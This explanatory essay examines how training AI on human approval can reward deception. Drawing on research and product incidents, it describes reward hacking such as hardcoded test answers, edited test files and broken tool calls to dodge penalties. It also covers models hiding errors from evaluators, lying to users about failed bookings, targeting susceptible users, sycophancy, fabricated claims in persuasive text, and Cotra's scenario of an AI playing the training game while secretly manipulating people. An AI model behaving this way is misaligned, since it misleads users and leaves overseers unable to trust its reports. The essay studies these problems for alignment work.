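It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates it less but it is really worse:

$$\bar{E}^{-}(\pi) < \bar{E}^{-}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Switching off the error messages is deceptive inflation. In the example with 20% suspicion, the evaluator overestimates that policy by 3.2 points on average and judges the open installation correctly. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the time to plan what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the advisor better informed, but waste the time they could have spent planning.

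Their main theorem compares a policy that is really best with a policy that looks best to the evaluator. If neither policy is best in both respects, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

Moving from the policy that is really best to the one that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers *J*, so the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

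Overjustification misleads nobody, so it is not manipulation, but it means that evaluators cannot solve the problem just by being more suspicious. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 20% of the time. Trying it is worth −1 on average, so the AI should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. An evaluator with 70% suspicion takes the lack of CUDA output in the log for a hidden failure and, with *r* = 5, values it at −6. RLHF then trains the AI to attempt the installation openly, although it will probably fail.

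In another example, no level of trust from the evaluator leads the AI to the right choice. The AI has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The best choice is to install NumPy with the normal settings, which record only errors. But a successful installation then leaves the same log as no installation. If the evaluator is trusting, the AI scores highest by skipping NumPy, since it gets credit for the work without the risk of a visible failure. If the evaluator is distrustful, the AI scores highest by printing a long record of the installation that the evaluator would rather not read.

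The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that a single evaluator with fixed preferences compares pairs of logs. The evaluator usually chooses the log with the higher expected value and makes mistakes mostly when the two are close. The theorem also assumes that RLHF has unlimited comparisons to learn from and finds the policy that best satisfies the preferences it has learned. Real evaluators are less consistent, but Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

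The evaluator also doesn't know exactly how the AI behaves. An ideal reasoner who did know would judge the AI's policy correctly on average, so $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic, but the idealised case suggests that evaluators become harder to fool as they learn an AI's habits.

The model covers only some of the ways an AI could manipulate programmers. The evaluator's observations depend on the state of the computer, not directly on the AI's actions, so the AI cannot simply tell the evaluator that all is well. It also cannot change the evaluator's standards or mood. The theorem gives no minimum size for the errors. If evaluators see enough, the policy that looks best may be the best.

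Lang and colleagues also ask whether a training method could account for what the evaluator cannot see. They simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy. When they gave a method an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs, which nobody has in real training, it found the right policy in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, it still chose a policy that hid the errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI has switched off error messages, so nobody can work out from the evaluator's choices how much each kind of success is worth.

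### Wouldn't an intelligent AI know what the programmers meant?

Loosemore argues that no superintelligent AI would carry out such a plan. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities are uncertain and it often has to cut a search short. If the programmers told it that its plan resulted from a design error, it would have overwhelming evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong in this case. To carry on, it would have to contradict what it knew about itself and act as if it were infallible. Loosemore calls this assumption of infallibility the “Doctrine of Logical Infallibility”. A machine that ignored such evidence would presumably have been making similar mistakes all along, and Loosemore asks how it could ever have become superintelligent.

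The usual reply, like Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, is that an AI can know what the programmers meant without caring about it. When the payroll programmers protest that they wanted fewer crashes, not fewer crash reports, the AI can believe them completely. Their protest is evidence of what they wanted, but it doesn't show that deleting the reports was a bad way to get a high score, except to the extent that they are now annoyed. An AI that knows it is fallible should doubt its estimate of *p* and allow a margin for error, perhaps by deleting reports only when it puts the risk below 10%. It has no similar reason to doubt its goal, because it didn't arrive at that goal by reasoning. Understanding the programmers may even make matters worse, since an AI that knows what they care about also knows which crashes they will look for.

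A commenter on Loosemore's essay asks whether an AI driven to seek the truth would come to care about real benevolence. That drive would lead the AI to learn what benevolence is, just as a fraudster may study honest accounts, but something else would have to make it act benevolently.

Intelligence could still help with safety if the AI's goal were to do what the programmers meant, or if it treated its instructions as imperfect evidence of what they wanted. Their protest would then change its plans, and a more intelligent AI would be better at serving them. Loosemore's argument works for an AI of that kind, but the designers would first have to build one.

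Loosemore is also right that the literal-minded genie of these stories is a poor description of current systems. If someone asks a current language model to make a website's users happy, it will usually suggest faster pages and clearer menus, much as a person would. These models therefore have much of the understanding Loosemore expected, but their training determines how they use it when the action that would earn a high rating differs from what the user intended.

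### Does training produce an AI that wants approval?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that training a system with reward need not make it want reward. This challenges step 3, the assumption that the AI is a maximiser. Turner defends the view in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

Turner starts from how the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network. Suppose a model finds a bug by following a failing test back to its source, fixes it and gets a high rating. The algorithm then strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the fix. If those processes dealt with tests and source code, the model becomes more inclined to follow up failing tests. This doesn't automatically give it an interest in ratings. Similarly, evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but the humans it produced care about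 many things besides the number of their descendants, such as food and friends.

A system that had come to care about good code would have a reason to leave the rating system alone. If it gave itself top ratings regardless of its code, further training would make it care less about good code. Turner's argument shows that, for trained networks, step 3 does not follow merely from the use of reward. The argument does not cover AIXI, whose formula makes it search for the plan with the most reward.

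But an AI can manipulate people without wanting their approval. Suppose a model in training leaves crashes out of its reports in a fraction *q* of cases, at first simply because it tends to cut long error messages. Let $R_m$ be the average rating when it leaves them out, and $R_h$ the average rating when it repairs them and reports honestly. If a single parameter θ controls *q* through the standard S-shaped curve $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a common type of training algorithm moves θ on average in proportion to

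$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial \theta} = q(1-q)\,(R_m - R_h)$$

If $R_m$ is larger than $R_h$, training reinforces the habit of leaving crashes out, and the model does it more and more often. With the numbers from the payroll example, $R_m$ is 9 − 8*p* and $R_h$ is 7.4, so the break-even point is again *p* = 0.2. The habit happens to mislead people, but the model develops it without making a plan or predicting anyone's reaction.

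Lang and colleagues' theorem applies whether the manipulation is planned or reinforced, because it concerns which policy gets the best ratings, not how the AI arrives at that policy. They count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to deceive.

The difference matters once conditions change. For an AI that plans, *p* is the chance that the programmers will notice this time, while for a habit it is how often evaluators noticed during training. Suppose evaluators noticed 10% of hidden crashes in training, and the company then hires an auditor who notices 90%. An AI that plans will stop hiding crashes when it learns about the auditor. A model with the habit will probably keep hiding them, and the auditor will notice most of them.

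Suppose evaluators noticed 90% of the crashes left out of reports in training, but customers notice only 10%. A model that has learned the habit of honest reporting will probably keep it, but an AI that plans will start hiding crashes as soon as it is working for customers. The planning AI can also use a method it never tried in training. Training cannot reinforce something the model has never done, because the formula gives no change when *q* is 0. Tests before release are therefore much more likely to reveal a habit than a plan.

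### Cotra's argument for expecting planners

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra gives a reason to expect that training on approval will produce AIs that plan how to get it. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex becomes good at making creative plans. It also comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works and how the people who rate it think, which Cotra calls "situational awareness".

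Human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceit will sometimes get a higher rating than honesty. An AI that predicts the evaluators' reactions can match an honest AI on the tasks they judge correctly and outscore it on the rest. Suppose they judge 95 tasks out of 100 correctly, and both AIs score 8 on each of those. On the other five, the honest AI scores 5 and the other scores 9, so the honest AI averages 7.85 and the other 8.05. According to Cotra, training pushes Alex towards the higher score, so Alex learns to “play the training game” by appearing safe and helpful at all times while secretly manipulating people when that raises its reward.

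Punishment may not correct this. If Alex tried to seize control and humans stopped it, Cotra expects Magma would give it a large negative reward. That would probably make Alex more patient and calculating, so later warning signs would be harder to see.

Cotra describes the scenario as simplified. It assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback is enough to produce extremely capable systems, and that companies take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions.

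Turner's objection applies to the claim that training pushes Alex towards the higher score. A strategy can score higher without training ever producing it. In the example with 100 tasks, the honest AI scores only 0.2 points lower, and if honest habits form early, there may be little pressure to replace them. But Cotra's argument does not require Alex to want reward for its own sake. An AI with some other aim could play the training game because high ratings help it stay free to pursue that aim.

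Turner has also given up part of the original argument. In 2022 Turner argued that a system would form its main goals before it had any concept of reward, as children come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models are different because, before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text that includes discussion of reward and AI training. They may therefore already contain ideas about getting a high reward, which reinforcement learning can strengthen.

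For this and other reasons, Turner now thinks it more likely that a trained system will pursue reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not, by itself, produce a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. On this view, a model that writes the expected test answers directly into its program has found an unintended way to do the task, and doesn't necessarily care about the reward itself. Even so, the programmers may believe that the program works when it doesn't.

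Researchers can test whether a model acts on its beliefs about the people or programs that rate it by changing those beliefs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards one kind of behaviour while the developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If the model acts on its beliefs about the grader, each copy should do what it thinks the grader rewards, whereas both should behave the same way if the model works purely by habit.

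A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, which had received no safety training, broke an explicit promise to be honest 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Habit alone does not easily explain this pattern, which fits Cotra's expectation that training favours systems that consider how people or programs will rate them.

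Højmark and colleagues' test does not show that o3 wanted approval for its own sake, the possibility Turner doubts most. The test would give the same result for an AI that values high ratings in themselves as for one that uses them to avoid modification. The two would behave differently if the programmers' ratings stopped affecting the AI, because the second would then have no reason to please the programmers.

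## What has happened when AI systems were trained on human approval

### A coding model that learns from its users

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model on the reactions of the programmers who use it, so the model's reward is a real counterpart of the satisfaction score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, Composer, and records how users respond to its work. It converts billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these interactions into rewards, and adjusts the model to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the new version does no worse on a set of standard tests, Cursor releases it and repeats the cycle.

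Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues wanted to train with real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training with real users avoids teaching the model to please an inaccurate copy of a programmer, but the model then learns to get good reactions from the programmers themselves, by any method that the rewards don't penalise.

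The measured gains were small. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and found that edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after the training, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Both figures measure what programmers did, which is only indirect evidence of how good the code was. A programmer who hasn't noticed a bug in an edit will keep the edit and won't complain. Better edits are the most likely explanation, but a model that had become slightly better at hiding its mistakes could produce the same figures.

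Composer also learned two tricks. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests it has to issue to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first threw away any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

Composer could learn to make broken calls even though Cursor had thrown those examples away. Suppose it succeeds at some kind of hard task 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, and a broken call earns 0. Training makes honest attempts less likely, so whatever else the model sometimes does in that situation becomes more likely, including broken calls. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

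Composer's other trick was to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask for clarification when an edit looked risky. Programmers sometimes want to be asked. But the reward function never made asking less rewarding than editing, however many questions Composer had already asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward function.

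In both cases Composer exploited the last step of scoring, where Cursor turned people's reactions into numbers. No programmer came to think better of the code, so the tricks were reward hacking but not manipulation. They were closer to writing tens into the ratings database than to lying about the crashes.

Jackson and colleagues think that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This is a fair description of faults that users notice. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, but the main difficulty is ensuring that it does. Composer's users currently react within about an hour of a suggested edit, so if the model learned to write code that breaks after a month,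 their reactions would not include complaints about the fault. Cursor expects future versions to work alone for hours before anyone looks. Users could then judge a finished result, but more of the work would go unseen.

### Programs that pass the checks people make

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training can make wrong programs harder for people to spot. They trained a small coding model on programming problems that came with about 34 tests each, enough to establish whether a program worked. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model had written before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one.

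Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a model of people's judgements, so they built a substitute. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) nearly as closely as the reviewers' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more closely than the program's actual correctness did (0.49).

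A parallel experiment used questions about long stories. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and reviewers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The experiment used two versions of the reward, one from a model that predicted people's judgements of such arguments and the other from a model that predicted votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

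| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |

In all three cases the outputs were correct hardly more often than before training. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. For programming, the rise is 18.3 percentage points.

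The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors reviewers look for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the reviewers thought of. Training had mainly changed the parts of the code that affected what reviewers would see. Making a program harder to read so that its faults go unnoticed is manipulation, whether or not the model plans it. A program that now passes two easy tests it used to fail is a borderline case of manipulation, because it is slightly better.

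Wen and colleagues also tried a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had trained to insert flaws when given a signal, but it did no better than chance on the models in this experiment. One possible reason is that these models had learned misleading habits without having anything like an intention to mislead.

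*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR 2026) has since challenged these experiments, based on an examination of their code. The training software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. In almost nine cases out of ten, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model never saw the story at all, so it could not check the answer and could reward little except how convincing the argument was.

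Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer language model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back to around chance, but it did not decline as the reward rose, unlike in the original experiment. The first result therefore depended on more than the missing text, and it may not carry over to other models.

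Their criticisms of the programming experiment are milder. The software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with human reviewers.

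In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say they made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They say they never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They add that popular training software often cuts text short, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have the same problem.

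This is a good reason to imitate a hurried reviewer, but not to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question. The repaired experiment suggests that when a model can do the task honestly, honest work may be the easier way to get a high rating. The programming result holds up better, but that training used no human ratings. The model learned to pass the kind of checks people make, which is close to learning to please them but not the same.

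### Developers who thought they were faster

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide when nobody is trying to influence it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a randomised trial it ran in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In a later survey report, METR (2026) puts the gap between the developers' belief and the measured effect at 40 percentage points, which means they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

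The trial did not establish why the developers believed the tool saved them time. Perhaps supervising an AI feels easier than typing, and easier work seems to go faster. If a company had trained its tool on these developers' estimates of how much time it saved them, the company would have rewarded the tool for slowing them down. The tool would not have needed to deceive anyone, because the developers had already drawn the wrong conclusion from what they saw.

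The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% less for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably drove others away. The sample therefore lost the people and tasks that AI helps most, which made AI look less useful, whereas losing dissatisfied programmers from a survey would make it look better.

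No similar update exists for the gap between programmers' believed and actual speed. METR says the 2025 trial, which had only 16 participants, is the only study it knows of that measured both in the same people. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added to their work. METR tentatively suggests that they remembered the earlier result and corrected for it. If so, programmers may be able to rate more accurately by learning how their impressions have misled them before.

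### Products that learn from their users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on approval can reward misleading people. They say this has already happened in products, though from optimising for users' feedback rather than paid reviewers' ratings. Micah Carroll had studied that danger in 2024 with Marcus Williams and other colleagues. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model, in tasks that included giving emotional support and booking travel. The trained models told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed, and encouraged a simulated drug user to take more drugs.

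Some of their experiments mixed susceptible users with others who would give such behaviour low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while treating everyone else properly. In terms of the payroll example, the models learned to cheat only the people who were unlikely to catch them. This makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible, an inspector who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users' descriptions, so the result is evidence of what training will exploit, not of how many real people are susceptible.

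In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed poor ideas so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it believed this had weakened another reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

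Meta had a related problem with the chatbots that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, which Meta tuned to increase engagement (how much people used the chatbots). They trained separate models to predict whether a user would react with a thumbs-up or carry on talking. The predictions seemed useful because they usually matched paid annotators' judgements of which version was better, but Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

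Much of the trouble came from when people click. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when a chatbot is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night, so the prediction model learned to score pleasantries highly. Users also seldom rewarded a clarifying question but often rewarded the concrete answer that followed it, so the model scored long answers above clarifying questions. Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many questions. In both cases, the number of questions did not reflect what users needed. Nie and colleagues also found that the prediction model could take shortcuts. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, get a different share of thumbs-up reactions from others, so the model could predict the reaction from the kind of conversation without assessing the reply.

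Optimisation went too far with version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, yet real engagement fell. The chatbot also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a very high predicted score as a warning, and recommend keeping that share below 65%. Meta still uses the predicted reactions to help select training examples, which optimises for them less strongly.

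The version 12 episode shows that predicted approval can diverge from use of the product. But engagement is also a proxy, since a chatbot that kept people talking by making them anxious would have passed Meta's test. Some bad habits that grow in training also don't come from the reward. When Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, apparently because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages.

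### When the product cannot change

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied tasks in which the AI could not earn approval by doing better work, as it could have in most of these cases. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A language model played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two messages. Qwen and Llama learned from the messages that won. Since nothing they wrote could improve the product, the candidate or the news, all the extra approval had to come from the presentation.

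Some of the gain may have come from clearer but still honest writing. But the models also made things up, despite instructions to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case described its soft silicone, a material the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

How often this happened varied a great deal. After the more elaborate of the two training methods, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's in about 57.5% of contests, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The share of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, which El and Zou report as a 14% increase. That is three or four extra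 pitches, and repeated checks of the untrained model differed by more than that.

El and Zou ran the experiments again with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Populist language in campaign statements and misrepresentation in sales pitches still increased on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So training for approval often made the messages less honest, but not always, and the effect depended on the audience.

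The researchers also tested whether the simulated audience was a reasonable guide to real people. Participants compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. They had no product to inspect, so they could not mark the model down for a false claim about silicone. The test does not show whether the false claims caused their preference. A customer who can inspect the watch case and return it is better protected against false claims, as is a programmer who can rerun the speed test.

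### How much flattery people reward

Training on ratings is more likely to produce flattery if people rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, people read an AI's response to an invented quarrel. In the other, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The AI took the side of some participants but not others. In both experiments, those whose side it took rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also surer that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

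In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The flattering AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice seems to have reflected how the conversation felt more than what they learned from it.

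But more flattery does not always get higher ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two more flattering ones. The ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction of the four, at 4.41, and the objective version had 3.76. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) used a scale from critical to extremely flattering. Participants found responses in the middle of the scale warmest, when the AI was supportive but balanced. Stronger flattery seemed less warm in most conditions, and participants could tell it was excessive.

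Cheng and colleagues had checked that their supportive AI endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it was close to an ordinary assistant. Although their results seem at first to conflict, all four studies are therefore consistent with people preferring a moderate amount of flattery to none. A system trained on ratings should then move towards that amount and stop, though the withdrawn version of GPT-4o seems to have gone past it. Even a system that stopped there would agree with users too often. The amount people like best also depends on what they notice, so a model that learned to flatter them less obviously could flatter them more without losing their approval.

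Being objective can also lose an AI approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people who used the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who used the ordinary one, though the overall evidence for a difference in confidence was borderline. A programmer who learns that a favourite design is flawed may feel the same way, and the feedback form has no way to record that the disappointment came from good advice.

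There is similar evidence from actual use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's picture of reality or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

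This is a correlation among people who chose to click, and some of them may have wanted the AI to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward in RLHF. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. Training an AI on its scores could thus pass on the users' preference for such answers.

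The benefit of using manipulative tactics is less certain than that of flattery. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to argue for a policy, an investment or a food supplement in conversations with members of the public. The studies had 10,101 participants, about a third of whom read information cards instead of talking to the AI. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden aim of persuading people.

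The extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. On public policy, both versions persuaded more people than the cards did, and about equally well. Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less persuasion, although attacks on other groups were associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues instructed the model but did not train it, so it had no chance to learn which tactics worked. A model trained on the outcomes would probably drop the appeals to guilt and keep whatever persuaded people. Counting manipulative phrases would then be a poor way to measure its influence.

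### Have any users' standards changed?

None of these experiments showed an AI lowering people's standards to get better ratings. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which a user had made a value judgement that was not really their own. They found many where this could have happened but none where it clearly had. They warn against concluding much from this, because their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. A user whose standards had shifted would see no harm to report. Even among users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, most expressed no regret.

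The quarrel experiments come closer, since participants judged their own conduct more leniently after talking to a supportive AI. But they may have come to see the facts of the quarrel differently or to expect less of themselves, and a single conversation is not enough to tell which. To find out, researchers would need to have participants judge the same conduct again months later, like the second rating of last year's unlabelled build.

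Developers became less willing to work without AI between METR's two trials, though nobody had set out to change this. By late 2025, many would not give up AI for half their tasks, even for pay. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Their refusal is sensible if the tools now save time, but it also means they no longer make the comparison that would show them whether the tools do.

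Present training methods are poorly suited to teaching an AI to lower users' standards slowly and deliberately. Composer's reward comes from reactions within about an hour, so training cannot link a change that takes a year to the messages that began it. But training can reward a message that works immediately and lowers standards as a side effect. If remarks that pages elsewhere are slower soon improve programmers' reactions, training will make such remarks more common, whatever their effect on the programmers' patience over a year.

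## Scoring the code by tests, later results and assisted review

If the trouble comes from scoring people's satisfaction, the obvious remedy is to score the code. The designers could reward the AI for code that passes a set of tests, meets a formal specification or runs quickly, without asking anyone how pleased they are. The chain from action to score then becomes much shorter:

$$\text{action} \to \text{code} \to \text{test results} \to \text{score}$$

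When tests score the code, the programmers' beliefs, standards and moods no longer affect the score. The AI gains nothing by blaming a network switch for its own crash, sending a survey on a Friday or getting two critics moved to another project. Of the six ways to raise the score without improving the code, only altering the record remains, which now means altering the test results.

In the payroll example, the tests might compute 500 payslips and compare each with one an accountant worked out by hand. Deleting the crash reports would not change the test results. But if the designers scored the AI on how few crash reports there were, it would have even more reason to delete them than when it was scored on satisfaction, because the programmers' annoyance would no longer lower its score.

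Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives the example of an AI that is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. A person watches the plate and presses a reward button on seeing an apricot, so a capable AI could also earn the reward by using a fake apricot or rewiring the button. Automatic tests remove the human observer, but an AI can still write a program that passes the tests without doing its intended job, much like the fake apricot. If it can edit the test files, it can also change them so that its code passes, which is equivalent to rewiring the button.

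A score based on tests can still depend on the programmers, because somebody has to write the tests and keep them up to date. If the AI persuades them that a failing test is obsolete, its score rises when they delete the test. Keeping the tests on a computer that the AI can't write to does not prevent this. Never changing the tests would prevent it, but then the tests would be wrong as soon as the tax rates changed.

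### What tests leave out

Designers turned to satisfaction because nobody has a complete definition of good code, and they face the same problem when they write tests. If the tests check 500 payslips, a program that stores the 500 expected answers and gets all other payslips wrong receives full marks, the same as a program that computes everyone's pay correctly.

A formal specification goes further by stating mathematically what the program must do, so a computer-checked proof can show that the program does it for every possible input. But the proof covers only what the specification contains. A sorting routine that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A specification for payroll software would have to include the relevant tax law. Nobody has a formal definition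 of code that a new colleague will find easy to read. Speed is easy to measure, but an AI scored only on speed could remove the check that catches duplicate payments.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows how the list of requirements grows. Cursor rewarded its coding model for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. It added rewards for style and communication, and penalties for faults such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. During training, the model started to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or to use only its terminal tool. Cursor added further rewards when it saw such behaviour, which works for the faults that somebody notices.

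Developers can also look for gaps in their tests before a model finds them. In mutation testing, they plant small defects in a working program and see which ones the tests miss. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a method in which a critic model writes new tests aimed at the missed defects. On five Python programs, this caught 105 planted defects that a single round of test writing had missed. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the two methods started from separately generated tests. Mutation testing finds only the gaps that the planted defects expose. A program that stores the expected answers differs from a working program by much more than a small defect, so it could still pass the improved tests.

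### How coding models cheat

Models do exploit these gaps. Some write the expected outputs into the program, some change the test files, and some look up answers they were not supposed to have. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents looking up answers on evaluation tasks, including tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which models submitted code to a simulated grading system and learned during training to alter the score directly instead of solving the task.

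Cheating rates differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results, from 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

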